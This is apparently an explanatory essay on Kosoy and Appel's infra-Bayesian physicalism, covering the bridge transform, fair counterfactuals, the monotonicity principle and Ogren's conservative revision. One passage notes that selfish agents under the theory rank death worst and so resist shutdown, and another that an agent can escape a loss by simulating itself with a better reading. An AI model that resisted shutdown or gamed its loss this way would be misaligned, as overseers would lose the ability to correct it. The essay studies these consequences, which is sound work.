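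A more detailed physical description can reveal more computations but never fewer. The lamp that is lit if a and b differ may have two chips behind it, one for each output. If the physical state includes both chips, it fixes a and b separately. Or suppose the partly reliable lamp flashes ten times, with independent errors. If we record only one flash, the upper probability that G's output is unrealised is 0.5. If we record all ten, that probability falls to about 0.08.

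A blurry photograph of the lamp adds detail to the physical state, but it depends on G only through the lamp. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding such detail doesn't change which computations are realised. This rules out one way of adding computations by redescribing the world, since details unrelated to G can't make G's output realised.

The transform doesn't depend on how large a physical difference is. Suppose we measure the lamp's brightness as a real number, and G's output changes it by a trillionth of a unit. The two cases have no brightness in common, so the world fully realises the output. If the change is exactly zero, the output need not be realised at all. The transform is continuous when Γ and Φ are finite, but Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that it can jump like this when there are infinitely many physical states.

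Combining hypotheses can also remove information. Suppose the lamp shows G's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. Under either hypothesis, the lamp's state determines the output. But in a half-and-half mixture of the two, where nothing physical records which kind of lamp it is, the lamp is lit with probability ½ whether the output is 0 or 1. The lamp's state then carries no information about the output, so the output need not be realised.

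Kosoy and Appel avoid losing information in this way by having their agent transform each hypothesis separately, drop the physical states, and only then mix the results. They show that this is equivalent to labeling each physical state with the hypothesis it came from.

It therefore matters what counts as one hypothesis. An agent could describe the two lamps as two hypotheses with probability ½ each, or as a single hypothesis in which someone tossed a coin while wiring the lamp and left no record. The agent would expect the same observations either way, but only the first description guarantees that the output is realised. The two descriptions really do differ in this example, because the wiring follows from the laws in the first and is an accident in the second. It is less obvious that a simplicity prior would always divide its uncertainty in the right place.

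### Changing the mathematics instead of the physics

Chalmers's counterfactuals change a machine's physical state. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, we instead suppose that a program has a different output and ask which physical states the hypothesis pairs with that output. No one has to specify a mapping, divide the machine into regions or say which interventions are admissible.

The counterfactuals themselves are strange because they can contradict mathematical facts. A chip could have been in another state, but if G outputs 1 on a certain input, it couldn't have output 0 on that input. Kosoy answers that the agent doesn't have to imagine a different arithmetic. As she explained to Filan, we form the counterfactual "the output is 0" by keeping only the contributions that give no probability to any other output. This works as long as the agent's uncertainty includes some such contributions.

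The two approaches disagree about the box with a delay switch and a roll of paper. If we treat G's states as having no parts, the box implements a G that copies its input. The box's lamp would show the sensor reading even if G flipped its input. If we are totally uncertain about G, the box need not realise anything about it.

Chalmers's definition and the bridge transform also give different results for Maudlin's Olympia, which uses an armature to replay a recorded run of a program π. By Chalmers's definition, adding a piece of metal that would jam Olympia's idle backups changes which program it runs. Under the bridge transform, the metal makes no difference if the hypothesis specifies the starting tape. If π's result on that tape had been different, the recording used to build the armature would have been different too, with or without the metal. If the hypothesis leaves open which tape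 Olympia receives, the backups matter to the extent that they might have to act.

Since computational universes list only outputs, the transform is worse at distinguishing algorithms that compute the same function. If a hypothesis includes the fact that the searching agent and the memorising agent in Soares's Heating Up game have the same outputs, a machine that realises one agent's output also realises the other's. To tell whether the search took place, we would have to add programs to Γ that return the search's intermediate steps, and check whether the machine's state depends on those steps.

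### Has the triviality problem gone away?

The bridge transform doesn't use the kind of mapping that Putnam's argument needs, one that someone can choose after the fact. If a hypothesis describes a rock whose states are the same whatever G outputs, then α can be the whole of Γ, and no other interpretation of the rock requires G's output to be realised.

Which computations a universe runs depends entirely on which outputs the hypothesis pairs with which physical states, and the definition allows any pairing. Take the calculator whose display matches G's output because both depend on the trillionth digit of π. The display realises only a fact about the digit if the hypothesis treats the digit and G's output as unrelated, but it also realises G's output if the hypothesis includes the theorem that connects them. Both verdicts are reasonable given what the hypothesis contains, even though the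 calculator is the same in each case.

A harder problem is how to get a joint belief from ordinary physics. Suppose the laws of nature and a complete initial state produce a history containing a chip that runs G. G does not appear in the laws. If we pair this history with every possible behaviour of G, the transform leaves G unrealised even though the chip is executing it. If we pair the history only with G's true behaviour, the transform counts G as realised, but it would do the same for a world containing only rocks.

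To get a useful answer, the reasoner needs a hypothesis with several possible histories, such as one where b is 1 and the lamp lights and another where b is 0 and the lamp stays dark. The reasoner has to know enough mathematics to see that the chip's behaviour depends on G's, but not enough to know what either of them does. An engineer is in roughly this position with a new computer. But we wanted to use the criterion to recognise the chip, and here the reasoner has to recognise it before applying the transform.

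*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows how this works in a toy model. The agent consists only of a policy and a memory tape, and has complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy. For each policy, the laws of quantum mechanics give the probabilities of what the agent and its environment will do. This connection between policy and physics is built into the model rather than derived by the bridge transform.

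Kosoy expects a simplicity prior to supply the connections between programs and physics. She told Filan that the prior should be something like Solomonoff's, which initially allows hypotheses that connect a program to physics in different ways or not at all. Evidence then favours some of them. For instance, an agent that runs a program on its computer can learn that the number on the screen is the program's output. She and Appel did not define the prior explicitly, though she thinks it would be easy to construct one.

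A simplicity prior would help with the rock. A hypothesis that G's output on the *k*th input matches the magnetic direction of the rock's *k*th atom is short, but the agent can refute it by computing a few outputs and measuring a few atoms. A hypothesis that fits a million atoms by listing exceptions would be very long.

But a rock already needs a long description. Suppose a million of its atoms point up or down at random, so any exact hypothesis has to include a list of a million bits. A rival hypothesis could include a different list of a million bits and add the rule that each atom's direction is the output of that atom's assigned program, flipped wherever the list has a 1. With the right list, the rival describes the same rock, but as realising a million program outputs. It is longer only by the rule. If the rule takes 100 bits, the rival has 2<sup>−100</sup> times the weight of the plain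 hypothesis. That is small enough to ignore in most decisions, but it doesn't shrink as the number of programs grows.

I think Kosoy and Appel have moved the triviality problem more than they have solved it. This is still an improvement, because an agent needs a prior over hypotheses anyway and can test many of the connections those hypotheses include.

### Are realised facts objective?

Two agents with different knowledge can get different answers from the bridge transform, even though physicalism is supposed to give the observer no special place. If G has proved that b is 1 and another agent hasn't, their hypotheses about the dead-battery world differ, and b is realised there only under G's hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel raise this problem themselves. If a hypothesis asserts a fact about computations, that fact is realised in every state the hypothesis allows, yet a hypothesis seems to be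 only an agent's subjective knowledge.

They tentatively reply that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the physical universe, so the universe now contains something that depends on the fact, namely the agent's state. A second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist should agree that the fact will be realised once the first has learned it. They conclude only that realised facts may be objective in some sense, and they call for a more formal theory.

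The reply is convincing for the universe that contains the agent. If G has proved that b is 1, the proof took place in that universe, so the universe's complete physical state includes traces of it. But a reasoner also has to evaluate hypotheses about universes that don't contain it. If G builds its theorem into a hypothesis about a universe containing only a single rock, the transform treats b as realised there, even though neither G nor its proof is in that universe.

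In conversation with Filan, Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would satisfy a theorem like Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that two people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability, even if they have seen different evidence. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to agents whose priors describe the world from their own points of view, because those priors aren't the same. The conjecture would need some limit on the mathematics that agents may build into their priors, since two agents who start out knowing different theorems can disagree about what a rock is running before either has observed anything.

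## How does an agent use the bridge transform to find itself?

An agent can use Kosoy's test for whether a universe runs a computation, and apply it to the agent's own program. In the example she gave Filan, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. Given a red room as input, the agent's program could output lifting the left hand or lifting the right. If the physical universe looks different in the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

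The agent needs its own source code for this test. It can get the code by quining, a standard trick that lets a program construct its own text. Kosoy doesn't think it matters that people can't do this, because a person who follows the theory is in effect running a procedure that can quine.

### One program for every history

Kosoy and Appel's agent alternates between acting and observing, up to a fixed number of turns. Its program takes the history so far (all past actions and observations) and returns the next action. The list of programs has one entry for each possible history, or several if an action takes more than one bit to write down.

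In a two-step version of the toy agent G, G sets its lamp, reads its sensor, then sets the lamp again. The history (1, 0) means that G lit the lamp and then the sensor read 0. G may have to act on five histories: the empty one, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). It outputs one bit on each, so it has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible policies. If G is the only program under consideration, these policies are the 32 computational universes.

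Now suppose G lights its lamp, reads a 1 from its sensor, and turns the lamp off. The physical state records all of this, so it fixes G's output on the empty history and on (1, 1) but leaves the other three outputs open. The set α, which contains the computational universes that physics leaves open, can include up to eight policies.

### Which histories are real?

Kosoy and Appel count a history as real if physics determines that the agent took the actions in it. More exactly, for every action in the history, every member of α must return that action when given the part of the history before it.

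| History | Are its actions fixed by physics? | Real? | Is G's next output fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | It contains none | Yes | Yes, lit |
| (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes, dark |
| (1, 0) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (0, 1) | No, G lit the lamp | No | No |
| (0, 0) | No, G lit the lamp | No | No |

The history (1, 0) is real even though the sensor never read 0, because the definition checks only what G did earlier, and the reading is the last item in the history. If G had a third turn, none of the longer histories that begin with (1, 0) would be real, because physics doesn't fix what G does after (1, 0). For a history to count as one the agent experiences, Kosoy and Appel also require physics to fix the action that follows it. Only the empty history and (1, 1) meet this requirement.

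The agent also has a computer on which it can run other programs, so a second condition requires that a real history contain no wrong answers from this computer. If the computer outputs 5 for 2 + 2, the agent isn't responsible for what it does next.

### Copies with false memories

To evaluate a policy π, the agent has to suppose that it follows π. The naive way is to keep only the pairs (*y*, α) in which G's outputs match π on every history. Kosoy and Appel instead require a match only on the real histories:

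$$C_\pi=\{(y,\alpha)\;:\;G_y(h)=\pi(h)\ \text{for every real history } h\}$$

Here *G<sub>y</sub>*(*h*) is G's output on the history *h* in the computational universe *y*. Kosoy and Appel call this the fair counterfactual.

Suppose a trickster builds a second copy of G and gives it the memory (0, 1), although G actually lit its lamp at the start. G loses 3 points unless this copy runs and keeps its lamp dark. Under the naive counterfactual, G avoids the loss by choosing a policy that outputs 0 on (0, 1). Under the fair counterfactual, (0, 1) isn't real, so G's policy doesn't constrain the copy. G assumes the worst about anything left unconstrained, so it expects to lose 3 points whichever policy it chooses. It can therefore ignore the trickster when choosing.

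Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent can't learn unless it trusts its own memory, so no theory could guarantee good results for an agent that was held responsible for what such copies do. They still call their definition tentative, because the only result supporting it so far is that the fair counterfactual never depends on what a policy does on histories that contradict that policy. A proof that agents using the definition learn well would support it much more strongly.

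The definition excludes only false memories of the agent's own actions. If someone simulates G from the start and feeds it invented sensor readings, the simulated G remembers its actions correctly, so its history counts as real under the definition.

### Scoring a policy

The agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis and drops the physical states. For hypothesis *i*, with prior weight ζ<sub>*i*</sub>, this leaves a set *B<sub>i</sub>* of contributions, which assign weights to pairs (*y*, α). The score of a policy is its worst-case expected loss under each hypothesis, averaged over the prior:

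$$S(\pi)=\sum_i \zeta_i\,\max_{\theta}\,\sum_{(y,\alpha)}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

The maximum is over the contributions θ in *B<sub>i</sub>* that put all their weight on pairs in *C*<sub>π</sub>. The loss *L* depends on the facts about what programs output and on which of those facts physics realises. The best policy has the lowest score.

Kosoy and Appel also define a measure of intelligence for source code: minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy scores at least as well as the policy the code follows. For example, if a quarter of random policies score at least as well as G's, G has 2 bits of intelligence.

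### Worlds with no copy, one copy or every copy

A hypothesis influences the agent's choice only if different policies lead to different losses under it. Suppose G's lamp shines on its own sensor, so that lighting the lamp on the first turn makes the sensor read 1. G loses 1 point if the sensor reads 0. Assume G is selfish in Kosoy and Appel's sense, which means its loss is the loss of its best-off copy, or the largest possible loss if it has no copy. The table compares two policies, both of which leave the lamp dark on the second turn. The last two columns add 0.01 to the loss each time G lights the lamp.

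| Hypothesis | Dark first | Lit first | Dark first, with charge | Lit first, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy of G | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| One copy, lamp shines on sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| G runs on every history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The first row adds the same amount to both scores, so G can ignore it. In the second row, G's choice changes the score by one point. If that hypothesis gave only probability *p* that anyone builds G's chip, the difference would be *p*. This affects the comparison in the same way as multiplying the hypothesis's prior weight by *p*, as G would do under Bayes' rule on learning that its chip exists.

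The third row covers the dovetailer, the short program that runs all programs. On the earlier figures, it far outweighs ordinary physics. If there is no charge, it doesn't affect the choice between the two policies, because some copy of G reads a 1 whatever G does, so both have the same loss.

With the charge, leaving the lamp dark is better by 0.01 in the third row, and the dovetailer's enormous weight makes this count for far more than the 0.99 points at stake in the second row. G would therefore leave its lamp dark and, in an ordinary world, lose a point. Kosoy and Appel admit that some loss functions, such as one that depends only on actions, don't suppress such hypotheses, but they call these cases contrived. A small charge for electricity isn't contrived, so the prior or the selfish loss function probably needs further protection against the dovetailer.

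### Agreement with ordinary environments

A theory that removes the boundary between agent and environment should still give the usual answers when there is one. Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory does for causal environments, where what happens depends on the actions the agent has taken and not on what its policy would have done on other histories.

Suppose the sensor reads 1 with probability 0.9 if G has lit the lamp and 0.4 if it hasn't. If G loses a point for a reading of 0, its expected loss is 0.1 when it lights the lamp and 0.6 when it doesn't. To turn this environment into a physicalist hypothesis, we take the complete history as the physical state, pair each policy with the probabilities it gives to histories, and remain totally uncertain about the policy. The bridge transform then realises G's outputs on exactly the histories that occur, and the scores are again 0.1 and 0.6.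 The theorem also covers environments that have some Knightian uncertainty of their own.

A second theorem adds a computer that can run other programs. It requires that the agent's policy not be entangled with those programs, meaning that the agent's beliefs about their outputs can't depend on its policy, and every policy must remain possible whatever the programs output. The environment may depend on both the policy and the programs' outputs.

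The theorem doesn't apply if the computer can run G itself. Kosoy and Appel say that an agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation. This follows from the view behind the theory, described in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), that something exists if the right computation is instantiated anywhere in the universe, in any way.

This means, strangely, that a selfish agent can avoid a loss by simulating itself with a better sensor reading. Suppose someone has taped over G's sensor so that it reads 0, and G has some turns left. After lighting its lamp on the first turn, G can ask the computer to run G's code on (1, 1). According to the definition, G has then experienced a reading of 1, and its best-off copy incurs no loss. A standard reinforcement learner would treat this simulation as a calculation that doesn't change what its sensor reads.

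### A quantum agent

The agent in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* records its observations and actions on its memory tape. The tape and the environment evolve together under the usual reversible laws, and measurements never collapse the quantum state. The Born rule, the standard rule for quantum probabilities, gives the outcome probabilities for each possible measurement on the agent and environment together, but the model doesn't constrain how the outcomes of different measurements are correlated.

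Suppose G measures a qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, reads 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, and then sets its lamp. The bridge transform gives a different answer from the Copenhagen interpretation, in which the state collapses and only one of the two histories occurs.

To see why, suppose G's policy is to keep the lamp dark after either reading. One of the paper's counterexamples includes a measurement that checks whether G and the qubit are jointly in the state this policy produces. The measurement gives "yes" with the following probabilities.

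| G's policy | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Dark after either reading | 1 |
| Lit after a 0, dark after a 1 | ¼ |
| Dark after a 0, lit after a 1 | ¼ |
| Lit after either reading | 0 |

Physics can leave G's output after a 0 open only if α contains one of the two policies that light the lamp after a 0. These policies give "yes" with probabilities ¼ and 0, so at most ¼ of the weight can leave that output open. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, by contrast, the probability that G does not read a 0 would be ½. The same ¼ bound holds for G's output after a 1, so at most ¼ + ¼ of the weight can leave at least one of the outputs open. Both histories are therefore realised with probability at least ½.

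The paper therefore describes the theory as a form of the many-worlds interpretation, but one that can assign probabilities to sets of branches. These probabilities agree with the Born rule at the extremes. The upper probability that an observation goes unrealised is close to 1 if the observation is very unlikely under the Born rule, and close to 0 if it is almost certain. The disagreement with the Born rule may also disappear as the number of possible actions grows, though nobody has proved this.

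Branches can also seem to disappear. The universe may be more certain to realise a short history than any of its continuations. The paper says this difference from the Copenhagen interpretation needs more study.

The two interpretations can also recommend different decisions. If the first measurement permanently determines how well the agent does, the physicalist agent usually gives more weight to the better branches. But if the agent can always get from any observed state to any other and its observations are complete, the best policies under each interpretation have the same long-run average loss. These results hold for both the naive and the fair counterfactual.

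In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, a friend measures a particle inside a laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. Suppose the friend wants Wigner to get a certain result. If she believes that her measurement collapsed the state, she will choose a different policy from the one that is best under standard quantum evolution. The physicalist theory gives the same policy as standard evolution.

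This is still a toy model, in which the agent is separate from the environment and the only programs considered are the agent's own. In a realistic version, the connection between the agent's policy and physics would come from an account of how the universe produced the agent, which the paper calls a theory of origin and only sketches. The paper also raises a concern about the definition of the bridge transform. The definition lets us replace computational universes using any function, which seems unnatural when each universe is a list of program outputs. The paper's results might still hold if this part of the definition changed.

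### Learning, priors and computing cost

Kosoy and Appel had hoped to prove that their agents achieve low regret, meaning that they do only slightly worse than if they had known the true hypothesis from the start. They expected this at least for cases where an experiment can reveal the truth at little loss to the agent. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems, though she hadn't found any new ones.

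In a later note, she points out that agents can't in general learn about the physical universe by trial and error, because some mistakes are irreversible. She proposes that they learn about mathematics instead. One part of the agent experiments by running computations on a simulator, then writes a program that will act in the outside world. She defines the agent as learning if, as training gets longer, its average loss approaches the best it could have achieved, but she doesn't prove that any agent satisfies this definition.

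The proposal also makes the agent ignore the side effects of its experiments, including any value or harm in the simulated events. G would then have no reason to simulate a pleasant sensor reading during training. Kosoy accepts that this departs from the updateless approach of the original theory.

The prior over hypotheses is another gap. In the same note, Kosoy sketches a prior based on programs that can look up outputs in two computational universes, the actual one and an alternative. Each program decides whether physics rules out the alternative, and it can decide that it does only after looking up an output on which the two universes differ. This captures the idea that physics can't depend on a computation without running it, but Kosoy offers this prior only as an example.

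Nobody knows how much computation the bridge transform requires in general. The two-step G has 32 computational universes and about 69 billion pairs (*y*, α) to which a contribution could give weight. The definition imposes a condition for each of the roughly 10<sup>48</sup> functions from the set of universes to itself. With ten steps instead of two, G would have 349,525 possible histories and 2<sup>349,525</sup> policies.

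A sensible method would avoid checking every function separately, and Kosoy and Appel give a direct formula that does this for causal environments. But a causal environment already specifies where the agent's actions and observations are. The transform is most useful for hypotheses that don't specify this, and no shortcut is known for them.

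## Can the bridge transform say that a computation is not running?

The bridge transform can't establish that a world doesn't run G, even where we might conclude that it doesn't, as with a lamp that stays dark whatever G outputs because its battery is dead.

To see why, consider only G's output on input 1, so Γ has two members, 0 and 1. Each contribution in the transform gives weights to triples (*y*, α, *x*), where *y* is the output, α is the set of outputs that physics leaves open, and *x* is the state of the lamp. Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform is downward closed, which means that moving any of a contribution's weight to a smaller α that still contains *y* gives another contribution in the transform. For the dead battery, one contribution puts all its weight on (0, {0, 1}, dark), where the output is unrealised. The transform must therefore also include one with all its weight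 on (0, {0}, dark), where the output is realised.

The property follows from the second condition in the transform's definition, which deletes any triple whose new output is not in α. A smaller α causes more deletions and so leaves less weight. A hypothesis that allows some set of weights also allows smaller ones.

### Why a finer description matters

Suppose the lamp's casing contains a hidden chip that stores G's output. If we describe the chip as well as the lamp, there are two physical states, "dark with 0 stored" and "dark with 1 stored", and each determines the output. If we describe only the lamp, we get back exactly the dead-battery hypothesis.

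Kosoy and Appel don't want a finer description to allow anything that a coarser one excluded, so the transform of the coarse description has to allow for the hidden chip. Kosoy told Filan that even a description in terms of quantum fields might leave out smaller things that encode many suffering people, and that an agent can never be sure it has reached the finest level.

This caution makes sense for a description of one lamp, but less sense for a hypothesis meant as a complete theory of physics. Such a hypothesis might include the claim that there is nothing further to find, but adding that claim would make no difference under the original transform.

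### Losses that can affect a choice

Downward closure also limits what an agent can effectively care about. Since the transform always allows a smaller α, an agent with loss *L*(*y*, α) has the same worst case as if it had the loss function

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\;y\in\alpha'}L(y,\alpha')$$

This function never rises when the world runs more computations. Kosoy and Appel therefore require the original loss function to have the same property, and they call this requirement the monotonicity principle. Kosoy told Filan that it was the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory.

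She illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Roughly speaking, the universe can run the agent on neither input, on one of them, or on both. The principle imposes four inequalities:

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green})$$
$$L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{green})\ge L(\text{both})$$

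The agent may prefer red to green or green to red, but neither must be the worst case and both must be the best.

Suppose the agent likes red rooms but hates green ones so much that it would rather not exist than see both. The table shows some losses for this agent that violate the principle, and the results of applying the formula for *L*<sup>max</sup> to them.

| What the universe runs | Loss we gave the agent | Loss that affects its choices |
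|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 0 | 6 |
| Green only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

If one action leads to neither experience and another leads to both, the agent should choose the first, because its loss is 5 rather than 6. But in the last column the first action has a loss of 10 and the second a loss of 6, so the agent chooses the second, and its hatred of green rooms has no effect on anything it does.

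The agent behaves this way because it assumes the worst about everything its description leaves out. It assumes that it is already seeing a green room somewhere, and another instance makes no difference because the theory doesn't count copies. It makes no such assumption about red rooms, because a hidden red room would be good news. A Bayesian agent might expect hidden rooms of both colours and would have no reason to treat them differently. Kosoy points out that worst-case reasoning doesn't lead to this result by itself. The agent's uncertainty must also allow any computation to be running somewhere, and downward closure adds that possibility.

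### Death and extra copies

Most familiar loss functions apply to a single complete history of actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel convert such a function into one that a physicalist agent can use. Let *X* be the set of histories that the agent experiences, including its action at the end of each, and let *d* be a complete history that continues *h*. The physicalised loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{h\in X}\;\max_{d\text{ continues }h}L(d)$$

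The agent assumes the worst continuation of each history, then takes the best result among its histories. If there are no histories, it incurs the largest possible loss.

The two-step version of G sets its lamp, reads its sensor, and then sets its lamp again. Suppose it loses 5 points if the sensor reads 0 and none if the sensor reads 1.

| What happens | Physicalised loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever runs G | 5 |
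| G lights its lamp, then someone smashes the chip | 5 |
| G lights its lamp, reads a 0, and acts | 5 |
| G lights its lamp, reads a 1, and acts | 0 |
| One copy of G reads a 0 and another reads a 1 | 0 |

In the second row, G's history stops after its first action. The worst continuation of that history includes a reading of 0, so G incurs the full 5 points. G therefore never gains by having its chip smashed, however bad the reading would have been. An extra copy can't hurt G either, because it only adds to the histories from which G takes the best result.

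Kosoy and Appel say this formula is somewhat arbitrary but the monotonicity principle is not. Any selfish agent that follows the theory must rank death as the worst outcome, if we hold program outputs fixed. They note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down.

The agent doesn't have to be selfish. If it cares about things it can't observe, its designers can give it a program for how those things change, and a history then counts only if the universe runs both the agent and that program. For example, they can give it a program for Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which simple rules update a grid of cells, if they want it to maximise the number of gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid). The principle still applies to these agents, so they rank the destruction of everything they care about as the worst outcome, and they never count adding a separate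 world as making things worse, even if everyone in it is miserable.

### Four responses

Many people believe that it is bad to create a person who will only suffer. Filan described two programs, one a happy man and the other a person who wishes they didn't exist. A physicalist agent can't want the first to run and the second not to. Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible.

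Their first suggestion is that perfect physicalists obey the principle but people aren't perfect physicalists. Human evolution didn't require us to be, and it took many centuries for people to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. We would then need a separate theory of how Cartesian agents should reason in a physicalist universe. Such a theory might add to each hypothesis a prediction of which of several copies "I" will experience being. This could explain why people have the preferences they do, but an agent that followed the original theory still couldn't act on those preferences for anyone.

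The formalism may also be wrong. Kosoy and Appel mention an easy repair, which is to keep only the contributions that leave as much as possible unrealised. They warn that the theory would then no longer behave well when an agent refines its hypotheses, and they expect the change to interfere with learning.

Perhaps, instead, people who seem to prefer death are not certain that death is the end. An agent has no experience of its own death, so an open-minded agent should give some probability to an afterlife. If G gives probability 0.2 to an afterlife with no loss, then its expected loss from having its chip smashed is 4 points, which is better than a certain loss of 5. This might explain some preferences about one's own death, but it is a much weaker explanation for the belief that we shouldn't breed animals that will only suffer, because an animal that never exists has no afterlife.

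The remaining response is to accept the principle's odd consequences. Kosoy later suggested that they might be less extreme because a finite universe can run only so many computations. An agent that values happy lives would then avoid simulating miserable ones, since they use up resources. But it would still consider a simulation of torture no worse than an idle computer. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something strange.

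### Hypotheses that allow absence

Marcus Ogren presents a way to drop the principle in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, using mathematics that he credits to Kosoy. It starts with what counts as a hypothesis about which computations run. A computationalist hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions on pairs (*y*, α), with the usual closure and mixing properties, that satisfies two conditions:

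1. Every pair with any weight has *y* in α.
2. For every function *s* from Γ to Γ,

$$\chi_{y\in\alpha}\cdot(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\Theta\subseteq\Theta$$

Under the second condition, a hypothesis that allows physics to leave an output open must also allow that output to be the correct one. For example, a hypothesis can't assign certainty both to G outputting 0 and to nothing in the world depending on G's output. If it allows (0, {0, 1}), it must also allow (1, {0, 1}). But it can allow (0, {0}) alone, because there physics has fixed the output. These conditions don't require downward closure, so a hypothesis can now exclude the possibility that a program is running.

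The conditions also constrain how computations depend on one another. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, the world runs a program Q exactly when another program P outputs 1, and that P can output only 0 or 1. The world must then run P as well. If physics did not fix P's output, α would contain computational universes with each output. By the second condition, the hypothesis must allow either universe with the same α. Because whether Q runs depends only on α, Q would run in both or in neither, and the supposed dependence on P would fail in one of them. If P has more than two possible outputs, the world may have to fix only whether the output is 1.

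To get such a hypothesis from a description of physics, Ogren uses the information order. One contribution is higher than another in this order if we can reach it by moving weight to larger sets α or by adding weight, without changing *y* or *x* for the weight we move. Contributions higher in the order therefore leave more unrealised. The conservative bridge transform has four steps:

1. Apply the original transform and keep only its maximal elements, those with nothing higher in the information order.
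2. Replace the computational universes in these using every function *s*, and delete any triple whose new *y* is not in α.
3. Add all mixtures of the results, and their limits.
4. Add every contribution with smaller weights.

Kosoy describes the idea as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

### The dead battery again

In the dead-battery world, again with total uncertainty about G's output on 1, the original transform includes every contribution on the four triples in which *y* belongs to α. The maximal elements are those with a total weight of 1 on triples where α is {0, 1}. Replacing one output with another deletes nothing from these, because {0, 1} contains both outputs. So the conservative transform includes only contributions that leave G's output unrealised.

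If the lamp works and shows G's output, neither transform can leave the output open. Suppose G loses 1 point if the world realises its output. The worst-case losses are then as follows.

| Lamp | Is the output realised? (original) | Is the output realised? (conservative) | Worst loss (original) | Worst loss (conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows G's output | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Dead battery | Possibly | No | 1 | 0 |

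G has no reason to prefer the dead battery under the original transform, but it can avoid the loss under the conservative one. The revision also allows for selfish agents that care about their worst-off copy, while the original theory covered only those that care about their best-off copy.

### What the revision gives up

The conservative transform keeps some of the original transform's properties. Ogren proves that applying it to its own result adds nothing, and that mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are still computationalist hypotheses. He also shows that the conservative transform can produce every such hypothesis, including those that obey the monotonicity principle.

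Under the original transform, learning more can only narrow down the possibilities. This is the main property that the conservative transform loses, as Kosoy and Appel predicted. Ogren gives a counterexample, which we can restate with the dead battery. At first G is totally uncertain about its output on 1, and the conservative transform leaves that output certainly unrealised. If G then restricts the hypothesis to an output of 1, the only possible α is {1}, so the output becomes certainly realised, although nothing about the lamp has changed.

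The hidden chip causes a similar reversal. If we describe only the dark lamp, the conservative transform excludes any run of G. If we add the chip to the description, G must be running. The first description was accurate but left out what was inside the casing, and applying the transform to it amounted to assuming that nothing relevant was there.

An agent can avoid this by including its doubts in the hypothesis. Suppose the physical states are "no chip", "chip storing 0" and "chip storing 1", and a chip always stores G's output. If the hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty about whether there is a chip, the conservative transform leaves open whether G is running. But adding an unknown state of the casing and allowing every pairing with G's output isn't enough, because the maximal contributions are still the ones in which the casing is unrelated to G. The agent has to think of specific ways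 its description might be incomplete, whereas the original transform allowed for all of them automatically.

Including the doubt in this form also brings back the original problem. The worst case again includes a hidden chip, so G loses 1 point with or without a working battery. To act on its preference, G needs a probability for the chip. If it treats the chip as a separate hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.1, its expected loss is 0.1 points with the dead battery and 1 point with the working lamp.

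Kosoy thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but, even in the revised theory, can't confidently learn that it is not. G could open the casing and find no chip, but it can't search everywhere else, so its confidence that a program is absent has to come largely from its prior. Ogren considers the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap, so it is still unclear how much the loss of refinement matters for learning.

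The revision also leaves the quantum results uncertain, because several of their proofs use the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, Kosoy told Filan, an agent never minds more computations running, so its worst case is the one with the fewest computations that still satisfies the Born rule for each measurement. At the time, she expected this to give a single world with ordinary randomness, except in unusual experiments that an agent performs on itself, whereas the later paper has many worlds. If the loss function can penalise computations, the worst case may no longer be the one with the fewest, so the results that rely on the principle would need new proofs.

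## Does predicting an agent run that agent?

Suppose someone removes G's chip, reads G's source code, works out the output and switches the lamp by hand. Whether this counts as a run of G may depend on how she works it out. Suppose G stores the sensor's reading, flips the stored bit 98 times and then shows it on the lamp. Since 98 is even, G's output equals its input. The table lists five ways to predict the lamp's state when the sensor reads 1, starting with the one that reproduces the most of what G does.

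| Method | How it works for G | Flips carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step simulation | Store a 1 and flip it 98 times | 98 |
| Optimised program | Check that the number of flips is even, then copy the input | None |
| Lookup table | Read the entry for input 1 | None |
| Proof about the output | Show that two flips cancel out, so 98 flips do too | None |
| Statistical guess | Note that G has usually copied its input before | None |

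The boundaries are not sharp. A compiler might remove 96 of the flips and leave two. A proof that goes through the flips one line at a time is more or less a simulation in logical notation. Whoever made the lookup table may have run G on both inputs to fill it in, so there can be runs of G in the table's history even if there are none in the table itself.

### Newcomb's problem

The method matters in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing otherwise.

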